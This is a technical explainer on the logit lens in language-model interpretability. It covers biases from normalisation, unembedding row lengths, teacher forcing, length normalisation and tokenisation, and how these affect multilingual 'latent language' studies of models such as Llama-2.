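# Known biases of the logit lens: teacher forcing, tokenisation and script

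## What the logit lens reads and where errors can enter

The logit lens is a method for reading a language model's intermediate states as words. A language model computes its next word through a series of layers, and a final output layer scores every item in the vocabulary. The logit lens sends the result of an earlier layer straight to that output layer, and the researcher looks at which words score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, and researchers now use it to study how models recall facts, copy text and translate.

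An example from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) shows the appeal of the logit lens. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where its translation should go. In Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, the last layer ranks 花, the Chinese word for flower, highest. Through the logit lens, the middle layers show "flower", an English word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

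Three properties of the output layer could each contribute to the lead of "flower", so that lead doesn't establish that the model goes from French to English and then from English to Chinese. Training has fitted the layer only to final states. The layer also scores pieces of words, and it may score some scripts higher than others whatever the state contains.

### From a state to a list of tokens

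Language models take in text as tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single byte. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Where a word splits depends on the model. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

At each token position the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream ($d$ is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest). Every layer adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the update as

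$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where attention brings in information from earlier positions, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The value after layer $\ell$ is the state $h_\ell$. For the next word, the state that matters is the one at the last position of the prompt.

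Three operations turn the final state into a prediction. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. In Llama-2 it is

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}},$$

with $g$ a vector of learned gains that multiplies the result entry by entry. (GPT-2 also subtracts the mean first.) The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then supplies one row $u_t$ for every token $t$, and the token's score, its logit, is the dot product $z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$. Softmax makes probabilities of the logits: $p(t) = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$.

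The logit lens performs the same three operations on an earlier state:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + \text{all later updates}))$ and describe the logit lens as setting the later updates to zero. The readout is therefore the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing, which never happens in ordinary training.

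At the last layer there are no later updates to drop, so the lens must return the model's own output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this for every prompt. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), a tool for watching readouts change over a model's training, checks it for every saved version of a model. The check catches coding mistakes, such as normalising the final state twice, as well as rounding errors. When Okada and colleagues stored the weights of a small model, Pythia-70M, as 8-bit integers, the top token at the last layer agreed with the full-precision one in only 52 or 71 percent of cases, depending on the rounding scheme. An exact match at the last layer does not validate earlier readouts, and Okada and colleagues warn that numerical fidelity does not make them reliable.

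### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The original post on the logit lens, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), builds on the fact that GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and, transposed, to turn vectors into token scores at the end. The vectors at both ends can therefore be read as tokens, and the post tests whether those in between can be too. It uses the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, and the input is the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

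The middle layers give sensible tokens, but very early layers often produce nonsense. The next layers produce shallow predictions, with the right part of speech and register, and then better ones. The distribution is often close to the final one long before the last layer. After "model with 175", early layers predict "million" and later layers predict a comma. After "an aut", the early prediction is "oreceptor", which later becomes the correct "oregressive". The input token almost never appears in the readout, which already after the first layer looks more like the output than the input.

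The post gives two reasons to expect the logit lens to work. First, each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information tends to stay in the same coordinates unless something moves it. Second, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. The post describes a hypothetical model in which every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and the next layers compensate. This model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 and lose no information, but the lens would produce gibberish at its middle layers.

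Later findings support that thought experiment. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two later families of open models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) attributes the uninterpretable readouts of early layers to the assumption that all layers share the same coordinates, and proposes a correction, the Jacobian lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) calls it surprising that the plain unembedding matrix works even somewhat on middle layers.

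The method spread anyway, largely because it needs no training and no labelled examples, only the model's own weights and one pass over the prompt. Lincroft and colleagues had thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research try it in a workshop, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in prompts of their own. The lack of training can also make the readout more informative. Wendler and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its readout matches the final output. On the "fleur" prompt the final output is 花, so a lens trained to match it would learn to turn an English-looking state into a Chinese readout, hiding the English they wanted to see.

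### From a state to a claim about language

Five steps separate the vector in a middle layer of Llama-2 from the claim that "the model passes through English", and errors can enter at each step.

1. Normalise the state. The gains $g$ come from training on final states. If a middle layer lays out the same information along different directions, or if a few very large entries dominate the square root, the result is a vector of a kind the output layer never learned to handle. The mismatch between a layer's format and the final one enters here, and the multiplication by $W_U$ passes it on to every score.

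2. Multiply by $W_U$. A dot product depends on the angle between the state and a token's row, but also on how long the row is. Wendler and colleagues measured the rows of the largest Llama-2 and found a mean length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Leave the gains aside, so that a normalised state has length $\sqrt{8192} \approx 90.5$, and take two tokens whose rows both have a cosine of 0.1 with it. The one with a row of average length gets a logit of 13.8. The one whose row is a standard deviation longer gets 15.8, which after softmax means eight times the probability, with no difference at all in direction. The review of Gurnee and colleagues' work suggests that the rows of English tokens may be slightly longer because English tokens are more common. That is a conjecture and not a measurement, but it marks the place where a bias by script or frequency would enter.

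3. Apply softmax. For two tokens, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is $(u_{\text{flower}} - u_{花}) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$, so a comparison between them does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Each probability taken alone does depend on it: where the readout is nearly flat, both words get almost nothing, however far apart they stand. Softmax has no preference among tokens, but it turns a constant offset between two logits into a constant factor between two probabilities.

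4. Combine token scores into a word score. Both words here exist as single tokens in Llama-2, which makes this an unusually clean case. Even so, there are other ways to begin them. Wendler and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start a word $w$, a set called START($w$). For "flower" it includes "f", "fl" and "flow", although "f" and "fl" could just as well start "fleur". For 花 it includes the first byte of the character's encoding, which also opens about four thousand other characters. *Semantic Gravity Wells* counts only the first token of a longer word. A further option is teacher forcing, which feeds the correct earlier tokens of the word to the model before scoring each later one. These recipes do not favour the same words, and this is where length and tokenisation distort the result.

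5. Attribute the word to a language. Many tokens belong to several: "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by picking their words with care, though 花 is also how one writes "flower" in Japanese. The harder problem is what an English token in a middle layer stands for. The state may represent the idea of a flower in no particular language, and the row for "flower" may simply lie nearest to it.

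Researchers usually average the scores over many prompts; Wendler and colleagues used 353 for translations into Chinese. Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error.

The tokeniser can also limit which examples a researcher can show. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the older Llama-2-13B, whose vocabulary has single tokens for Devanagari characters, to illustrate how a model converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Newer tokenisers, such as that of Llama-3, split those characters into bytes, so the readout shows fragments of characters.

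Few papers that use the lens set out these problems together. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, who followed a model of 1.7 billion parameters as it learned to translate single words, do so in their discussion of limitations. They name three:

- Teacher forcing introduces a bias that depends on a word's length and on how the tokeniser splits it. The bias remains even after length normalisation, that is, after dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens.
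- The output embedding (the rows of $W_U$) carries biases that depend on script, and these affect absolute scores.
- Intermediate states are not necessarily calibrated to the final unembedding.

They do not quantify any of the three limits in that discussion. The limits are separable. In the "fleur" prompt, both words are single tokens, so teacher forcing is unnecessary and there is no length bias, but a script bias between a Latin and a Han token and a poor fit between a middle layer and $W_U$ would both remain in full. The word "absolute" also matters, because if the offset lowered Chinese tokens equally in every layer, a researcher could still trust the rise of 花 from one layer to the next. But the offset is a dot product with the state, which changes from layer to layer, so a researcher can't assume the offset is constant.

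### What a state contains and what the model uses

Without these biases, the lens would fairly represent what a state contains, as far as tokens can express it. It still would not show whether the later layers use that content.

The lens can miss content as well as invent it, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the state lacks it. In an example from the 2020 post, GPT-2 reads a text that contains "when people say plasma" and, a little later, "when people say" again. It correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the lens's ranking only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy a rare word, in a form the lens did not show as a leading candidate. Wendler and colleagues explain this geometrically. A part of the state at right angles to the token rows adds nothing to any logit, yet later layers can still use it. In Llama-2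 the rows span the whole space, so no direction is strictly invisible, but some contribute very little.

A readout gives no direct evidence about whether the model uses the decoded information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the lens correlational and treats the decoded tokens as, at most, information that could be recovered from the state. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how much decodability and causal effect can differ, though it studied image models that count objects and used trained probes instead of the logit lens. In the last layer, the probes read the count accurately from the positions that cover the objects, but swapping the states there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered little, but swapping the states did change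 the answer.

Swapping of this kind, known as activation patching, is the usual way to test whether a model uses a state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a state from one run into the other and looks at the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a state from the Paris prompt makes the Rome prompt end in "Paris", that state was enough to cause the change. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, combine patching with the logit lens on small transformers that run the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations. In one of their two designs, the logit lens recovered the current link of the chain at the answer position every time. When they replaced the state there with one from another example, the model applied its next relation to the replacement, which is consistent with what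 the lens had decoded.

Copying a whole middle-layer state from a prompt for "neige" (snow) into the "fleur" prompt may well make the model answer 雪 (snow) instead of 花. This would show that the state carries the meaning, but not that the English word matters, because the swap replaces the entire state. Testing the English word would require changing only the part of the state that the lens reads as "flower", keeping the meaning fixed, and checking whether the model still outputs 花.

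## Scoring words of several tokens by teacher forcing

Most words take more than one token. In an example from *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2 has to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese. The middle layers show "prepar", a fragment of the English word. The correct answer, 准备, starts with a token that holds a single byte of its first character. To compare "preparation" with 准备 at a given layer, a researcher has to combine several readouts into one score.

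Wendler and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by choosing words that exist as single tokens. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied Japanese in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*. A single Japanese character often has no clearly defined meaning and may look the same in Chinese, so they used two-character words and scored them by teacher forcing. Later studies adopted the method.

### The procedure

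Take a prompt $x$ and a word $w$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$.

1. Run the model on the prompt, apply the lens to layer $\ell$ at the last position, and note the log-probability of $t_1$.
2. Append $t_1$ to the prompt, even if the model would have continued differently. Apply the lens to layer $\ell$ at the new last position and note the log-probability of $t_2$.
3. Go on like this up to $t_n$ and add the log-probabilities.

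The result is the summed score

$$S_\ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\ell(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised score

$$M_\ell(w) = \frac{S_\ell(w)}{n}.$$

No token can attend to later ones, so one pass over the prompt and the whole word gives every term. The logarithms are natural, so scores are in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Zhong and colleagues multiply the token probabilities, which is equivalent to using $S_\ell$. Körner and colleagues use $M_\ell$, whose exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's answers, also uses this geometric mean, but on ordinary model outputs, to reduce bias toward shorter or longer answers.

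### Why the last layer is a special case

At the last layer, $S$ has a clear meaning. A language model generates text one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before, and the chain rule of probability says that

$$P(t_1, t_2, t_3 \mid x) = P(t_1 \mid x)\,P(t_2 \mid x, t_1)\,P(t_3 \mid x, t_1, t_2).$$

So the product is the probability that the model's output begins with exactly these tokens. To get from there to the probability of a word takes a little more care, as Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, point out. Many tokenisers, including those of the GPT models, mark where a word begins and not where it ends. The tokens of "print" may then be the start of "printing". The correction is

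$$P(w \mid x) = P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x)\;\frac{P(\text{a new word begins} \mid x, w)}{P(\text{a new word begins} \mid x)}.$$

If a translation prompt puts the answer in quotation marks, scoring the closing mark as well would serve a similar purpose. A word can also be split into tokens in several ways. Even if the tokeniser splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability", the model can still produce it letter by letter, so the word's exact probability is the sum over all token sequences that spell it. When Pimentel and Meister applied the word-ending correction to two earlier linguistic analyses, the measured quantities changed significantly but the conclusions still held.

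At an intermediate layer $\ell$, the product is still formally a probability, but only for an imaginary model that stops at layer $\ell$ and feeds its own tokens back in. The researcher wants to know what the state at the end of the prompt represents, and only the first factor comes from that state. The second comes from a new position, where every layer up to $\ell$ has already processed $t_1$, so it partly measures how easily the model can finish a word whose first token is supplied. The product is therefore only a score when it is used to measure what the prompt's last state contains. This problem doesn't arise for the model's own output, because the model does continue from its earlier tokens.

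Later tokens seem to be easier to predict. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) had models complete facts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer is "New York City". Using the tuned lens, they recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer reached the top of the ranking. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, the first token reached the top around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. One-token answers did so around layer 15. The one-token and three-token answers belong to different facts, so some of the gap between layers 15 and 27 may come from the difficulty of the facts, but the order within long answers is harder to explain that way. That order suggests that halfway up the model, teacher forcing can already raise a word's score because of its ending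 while its beginning is still unreadable.

### Why longer words score lower

In an invented example, a layer's readout is nearly uniform over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so every token has a probability of about 1/32,000 and a log-probability of about −10.4. A one-token word then scores −10.4 and a three-token word −31.1. This gap is a factor of about a billion in probability, and it would be there whatever the state contained.

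How much the gap matters depends on the plot. On a linear probability scale, both words appear at zero and no reader would notice it. On a log scale, or in a ratio between two languages, it could dominate the early layers. The penalty per token also rises with vocabulary size. The three models in the 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues have vocabularies of 32,000, 43,176 and 96,867 tokens, so a uniform readout would lower a word's log probability by 10.4, 10.7 and 11.5 nats per token, respectively.

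Trained models do not produce uniform outputs, but splitting a string into several tokens still lowers its probability. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary by merging pairs of existing tokens one at a time, in order of a criterion such as frequency, and stops at a size chosen beforehand. Strings just before and just after this cutoff are much alike, except that the former have their own tokens and the latter stay split. A jump in log-probability at the cutoff therefore estimates the effect of splitting (economists call this a regression discontinuity design). Simply comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would not isolate this effect, because tokenisers give single tokens to common strings.

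In a model of 57 million parameters with a cutoff at 32,000, strings with their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, against an estimated −10.60 if they had been split. With this difference of 2.88 nats, a string can be roughly 17 times less probable just because the tokeniser splits it. In a model of 850 million parameters, the difference was around 1 nat, a factor of 2.7. The difference fell sharply early in training and then slowly grew again, at least in the small model.

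The same paper proves that the effect is zero for a perfect model, since the tokeniser should not change how likely a string of characters is. For a model with uniform output, it proves that the effect is about $\log|V|$ or more, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. This is also the penalty for one extra token in the invented example. An early layer with a nearly flat readout would be close to the second case, even inside a well-trained model. This is an extrapolation, because Lesci and colleagues measured the final outputs of fairly small models trained on English. There is no reason to think that 1 nat, or 2.88, is the right amount to add back to a score at layer 12 of some other model.

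### What dividing by length does

Length normalisation solves the uniform case exactly, since both words now score −10.4. It fails in a different case, also with invented numbers:

| Word | Token probabilities | Sum | Mean | First token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Three tokens | 0.02, 0.90, 0.95 | −4.07 | −1.36 | −3.91 |

At the end of the prompt, the readout gives the one-token word five times the probability of the other word's first token. Summing the log-probabilities keeps that order, but averaging them reverses it, because the two nearly certain later tokens raise the longer word's mean. If every later token is certain, the mean for a word of $n$ tokens is $\log p(t_1)/n$. A three-token word whose first token is no more probable than any other token in a uniform readout would then average −3.5, the same score as a one-token word with probability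 0.03.

This reversal also happens with real words. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether small models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, prefer the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. For some verbs the tokeniser gives the plural ("admire") one token and the singular ("admires") two. With sums, the models started out preferring the one-token plural and gradually learned to choose by the subject. With means, once the early stage of training was over, the two-token singular always won. Michaelov and Arnett call the normalisation "too strong". A researcher who had only seen the normalised scores would conclude that the models had no grasp of plural agreement for these verbs. (The early preference for the plural under sums isn't purely an effect of length. The plural forms are also more frequent, and the same preference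 shows up for verbs with one token in both forms.)

Dividing by $n$ also overshoots on the figures from the causal study. A string that scores −7.72 whole and −10.60 in two pieces has a mean of −5.30 when split, so the split score goes from 2.9 nats below the whole score to 2.4 above it. Dividing by $n$ assumes that every token is about equally uncertain, but in practice the first token of a word carries most of the uncertainty.

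### Copying and translating in a 1.7-billion-parameter model

The study by Körner and colleagues relies on normalised scores, but several of its experiments don't use them. They trained a 24-layer model from scratch on about 37 billion tokens in English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. English made up half of the training mixture. They saved the model 200 times during training.

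The test set has 100 concepts in all 72 directed language pairs, or 7,200 word pairs. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a word to translate. Early in training, the model mostly copied. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, up to 56.3 percent of its outputs were the source word or one of the example words. At around 11 billion tokens, it began to produce translations that share no token with the source word, and copying declined. Final accuracy was 32.1 percent.

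To find where in the model copying and translating compete, Körner and colleagues used the lens to score every concept in all nine languages, whichever language the prompt asked for. When a concept had several valid translations, they kept the one that scored highest at the final layer and followed it through all layers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) instead adds the probabilities of all synonyms, which favours languages with more listed synonyms. Choosing the best synonym reduces this bias but does not remove it, since a longer list offers more chances of a high score. Because the choice is based on the normalised score, it also favours long synonyms with predictable endings, even before layers are compared.

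Their main measure is the translation-over-copy margin,

$$m_\ell = M_\ell(w_{\text{tgt}}) - M_\ell(w_{\text{src}}),$$

where $w_{\text{tgt}}$ is the translation and $w_{\text{src}}$ the source word, together with its change from one layer to the next, $m_{\ell+1} - m_\ell$. A negative change marks a step that promotes copying. Such steps appeared from layer 7 to 8, from 12 to 13 and, more weakly, between 15 and 17. They formed early and stayed in place, while most other steps came to favour translation slightly. The scores of the nine languages lay close together in the lower and middle layers and separated from about layer 15.

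In the first of two kinds of intervention, Körner and colleagues used ExPLAIND, which divides a model's loss among its parameters and training examples, to find parameters that seemed to promote or suppress copying. They then doubled or halved those parameters and looked at what the model wrote. Doubling a set of attention weights in layers 0 to 2 nearly tripled copying in the final model. Halving them cut the number of exact copies from 2,203 to 964 and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points, mainly on words where copying gives the right answer. In layers 6 to 9, however, both doubling and halving the selected parameters made the model copy more words from the examples.

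The second intervention swapped layers between saved versions of the model. The bottom layers (0 to 9) and top layers (16 to 23) came from the end of training, and the middle layers (10 to 15) came from an earlier point. The combined model reached 90 percent of the final accuracy with middle layers trained on 18.8 billion tokens, and 98 percent with middle layers trained on 25 billion. The middle layers were therefore largely ready for translation well before the original model could make full use of them.

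### Which of these results length could affect

The margin compares two words that often differ in length, so both errors described above can affect its sign at any one layer. Its change between layers seems more reliable because the number of tokens in each word stays fixed, but normalisation can also change the margin between layers when the words share tokens.

Suppose the source word has the tokens $a, b$ and its translation $a, c, d$. Both words begin with $a$ after the same prompt, so the probability of $a$ can't favour either. With sums it cancels. With means, the margin is

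$$m_\ell = \tfrac{1}{3}(\log p_a + \log p_c + \log p_d) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\log p_a + \log p_b),$$

which leaves $-\tfrac{1}{6}\log p_a$ behind. If $\log p_a$ rises from −6 to 0 over a few layers and nothing else changes, the margin falls by one nat. The plot would show layers that promote copying, although the readout has only become surer of a token that both words need.

Teacher forcing may also inflate the score of the source word, because the word appears in the prompt and its first token is supplied as the start of the answer. Transformers are known to have mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. The scores of the second and third tokens could therefore jump at the layers where copying operates, even on prompts where the model would never have chosen to copy. Some of the drop from layer 12 to 13 might reflect this ability to continue a copy rather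 than a preference for starting one. Computing the margin from first tokens alone, for pairs whose first tokens differ, would help tell the two apart.

Teacher forcing can also bias comparisons between groups of words. Körner and colleagues found higher scores in the upper layers for translations that share more tokens with the source word. This may be because related words in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "incorrectamente" and its translation, are longer and have more predictable endings. They also found that during training some upper layers lowered the scores of translations that share tokens with the source, but not those of other translations. A fixed difference in length can't explain that result, because it compares the same words at different points in training, but a change in how well the model predicts the ends of words could.

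The curves for the nine languages lie close together in the lower layers. This may reflect a representation shared between languages, or a readout that hardly distinguishes any words, since under length normalisation a flat readout gives every word in every language the same score.

Layer swapping gives stronger support for such a shared mechanism, because it measures accuracy on words the model generates freely. The parameter-scaling experiments and the basic finding that copying comes before translation also rest on freely generated words, so none of these results needs a lens score. A longer answer still gives the model more chances to go wrong, but the words are the same before and after each intervention. Körner and colleagues did use the lens to help decide where to divide the layers into blocks, and ExPLAIND uses the loss on the answer's tokens, which is itself a teacher-forced quantity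 at the last layer. Those choices affected which parts they altered, but not how they counted the results. The scaled parameters lie in layers 0 to 2 and 6 to 9, so no scaling experiment tests the apparent copying steps that the lens showed at layers 12 to 13 and 15 to 17.

### Opposite errors in two multilingual studies

Zhong and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens without normalising. They compare Llama-2, trained mostly on English, with models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. On fill-in-the-blank questions in those languages, the middle layers of Llama-2 gave more probability to the English answer. Models trained from scratch on two languages mostly favoured the specialised language, and English models with further training in a second language gave mixed results.

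Multiplying token probabilities puts the language with more tokens per word at a disadvantage. If Llama-2 needs more tokens for a Japanese answer than for the English one, part of the English lead comes from the multiplication. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Swallow, one of the Japanese models, started from Llama-2 and has 11,176 more tokens in its vocabulary. If these are mainly Japanese, as one would expect, Swallow splits Japanese words into fewer tokens, and they would score higher even with no change in its middle layers. Token counts could also contribute to the low scores of Arabic answers in the Arabic models, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to possible flaws in their machine-translated word list.

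Length probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the "préparation" example, the top token in Llama-2's middle layers is "prepar", while LLM-jp, trained from scratch on Japanese and English, shows 準備, the Japanese word for preparation, in its intermediate layers before producing a Chinese answer. These readouts are taken at the end of the prompt, without teacher forcing. However, they are single examples and don't show how large the English lead would be without the effect of length.

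Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, used the same procedure with length normalisation to score whole answers to multiple-choice questions, in the language of the question and in English. In the larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, some middle or later layers favoured the native text, while smaller models leaned toward English. Length normalisation probably creates the opposite error, because a sentence that the tokeniser cuts into many small pieces contains many easily predicted tokens, which raise its mean score.

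Models of one family share a tokeniser, so the difference between small and large Gemma models can't come from token counts alone. The comparison across languages is more vulnerable to bias from token counts. Lim and colleagues found that models tended to be less accurate in languages where the middle layers favoured native text over English. But languages with little training data tend to have both longer tokenisations and lower accuracy, which could produce some of the correlation even if the internal processing were the same in every language. Their steering experiment avoids this difficulty. Adding a vector that pushed states toward English improved the smaller models' answers.

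### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare only words with the same number of tokens. No word is then penalised for having more tokens than another, and summing or averaging the token scores gives the same ranking. However, the endings of some words may still be easier to predict. The restriction also changes the sample, because a three-token English word is usually rare or long, while a three-token word in a language the tokeniser handles badly may be common. The strictest version compares only single-token words, which excludes every word the tokeniser splits.

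Reporting the first token separately seems the most useful addition, because only its score comes from the state at the end of the prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* scores longer words by their first token alone. The results of Gupta and colleagues are a good reason to at least show this score next to the full one, since an average over tokens that become readable at layers 27, 20 and 12 describes none of them. But the first token can be ambiguous. When Körner and colleagues asked for the French translation of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), their model copied the first token, "irr", and went on to write "irréparable". From the first token alone, a researcher could not have told whether the model was copying the German word or starting a French one. For two words with a common beginning, a researcher could supply the shared tokens and compare the first ones that differ, but the model would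 then have already processed part of the answer.

Another option is to divide the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens. The divisor then doesn't depend on the tokeniser, though the sum still does. The choice of unit also causes problems when comparing words across scripts. If "flower" and 花 both have a sum of −6, "flower" scores −1 per character and 花 scores −6. Per byte, the scores are −1 and −2, because 花 takes three bytes.

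A more thorough approach converts the distribution over tokens into one over bytes, as *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) does to train byte-level models from token-based ones. The probability of a first byte is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that start with it. For each later byte, the method keeps only the tokens that match the bytes so far. The quick version drops tokens that end too soon. In the paper's example, the token "is" has a probability of 0.125, which the method redistributes among longer tokens such as "isk" when predicting the third byte. Keeping "is" would require running the model again. Applied to a lens, this conversion would give every script the same unit, but predictions for bytes beyond the first token would still come from states that have processed part of the answer.

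A researcher can also follow one word through the layers instead of comparing words. The word's token count never changes, so a fixed penalty per token can't explain a rising score. This assumes that scores from different layers are comparable, which is a separate problem. Length also affects the shape of the curve. A one-token word has one rise. Given the timing Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B, the score of a three-token word would start climbing around layer 12, when its last token becomes readable. That is some fifteen layers before the lens could pick out the word from the prompt alone.

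## How the tokeniser decides which words can be read

Reading only the first token of a word avoids teacher forcing, but a word can have several possible first tokens. A model can write "flower" as a single token or start it with "fl" or "f", and each of these can come with or without a leading space.

### Adding up the tokens that can begin a word

To build START($w$), Wendler and colleagues search Llama-2's vocabulary for every token that matches the beginning of the word, with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian words they add tokens that stand for single bytes. The word's score at layer $\ell$ is the total probability of the set:

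$$s_\ell(w) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{START}(w)} p_\ell(t \mid x).$$

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) uses the same score to compare several ways of inferring a model's latent language.

START($w$) includes the first token of every way the model can split $w$. At the last layer, the score is therefore never lower than the probability that the model will write $w$. It is usually higher, because the same tokens also begin other words. For example, "f" can begin "flower", "four" or "friend".

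Fragments are hard to interpret, even for a human reader. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the readout for one prompt, such as "The currency of Japan", from the readout for another, such as "The capital of Japan". The top tokens include "loc" and "lat", which the paper counts as pieces of location words, and "predec" and "obe", which it counts as noise. The location reading is plausible given the prompts, but "lat" could also be the start of "later".

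Words in related languages often share their first tokens. If the last layer gives "fl" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of "fleur", then "flower" also scores at least 0.9. The same probability is counted once for each language, so the scores of several languages can add up to more than 1. The Chinese word 花 doesn't share a first token with "flower", so this overlap can raise the English score on French prompts but not on Chinese ones. Bayazit and colleagues keep words that share a beginning with their English translation in a set of 16,146 translation prompts covering nine languages.

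Checking for identical words isn't enough to prevent this. Zhong and colleagues made sure the English and French answers in their test differed, but some English answers were also valid French words with similar meanings. They suspect this is why Lucie-7B, trained on roughly equal amounts of English and French, sometimes favoured the English answer in its intermediate layers.

In the "préparation" prompt, the answer comes directly after an opening quotation mark, where no space belongs, but Llama-2's middle layers still show "prepar" with a leading space. A token set without variants with a leading space would miss the English word entirely. But including them gives languages that put spaces between words two versions of many tokens, while Chinese, which doesn't use spaces, gains little.

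The number of admissible tokens also matters in itself. Suppose START("flower") has eight members, START(花) has two, and the readout is uniform over 32,000 tokens. The scores are then 0.00025 and 0.00006, and both words appear at zero on a plot. But researchers sometimes turn the scores into shares,

$$q_\ell(w) = \frac{s_\ell(w)}{\sum_{w'} s_\ell(w')},$$

where the sum runs over the candidate languages' words for the same concept. English now gets 80 percent and Chinese 20, although the state contains no information about either. With a uniform readout, each language's share is simply its share of the starting tokens.

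The early layers of Llama-2 come close to this case. Wendler and colleagues measured an entropy of around 14 bits there, where a uniform readout would have about 15. Their plots don't show the effect because they use raw scores. Bayazit and colleagues also plot raw scores, but they use shares to calculate how mixed the languages are and to compare languages over ranges of layers. Where the raw total is tiny, these shares may reflect the vocabulary more than the hidden state, so reporting the total next to them would help.

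START($w$) can also miss a word that the readout shows. It covers the spellings of one word, so "blossom" adds nothing to the score of "flower". It also covers only one script. Gurgurov and colleagues found word fragments in Latin letters in the last ten layers of models that were about to write in another script. If a researcher builds START($w$) for a Hindi word from its Devanagari spelling, the set leaves out these fragments.

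### Words chosen to avoid ambiguity

Wendler and colleagues dealt with much of this by selecting words before they ran the model. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, and found 139, mostly nouns. For these words, comparing Chinese with English requires little more than comparing the probabilities of two tokens.

They then used DeepL, a machine translation service, to translate the words into German, French and Russian. Each word came with a sentence describing it, so that DeepL would pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. They dropped any translation that shared a first token with the English word, as "photographier" shares "photo" with "photograph". They also dropped words that DeepL translated differently on their own than in the sentence.

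| Language | Words left | Single tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |

French lost the most words, presumably because English has borrowed heavily from it. The remaining French words are the ones that look least like English, so they are a poor sample of French. The rule applies only to the words being scored, so French could still supply 118 source words for translation into Chinese.

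Zhong and colleagues describe this earlier work as limited to single-token words, but that is true only of its Chinese and English words. In Russian, 100 of the 115 words take more than one token, so the Russian results depend on START($w$) and its ambiguities.

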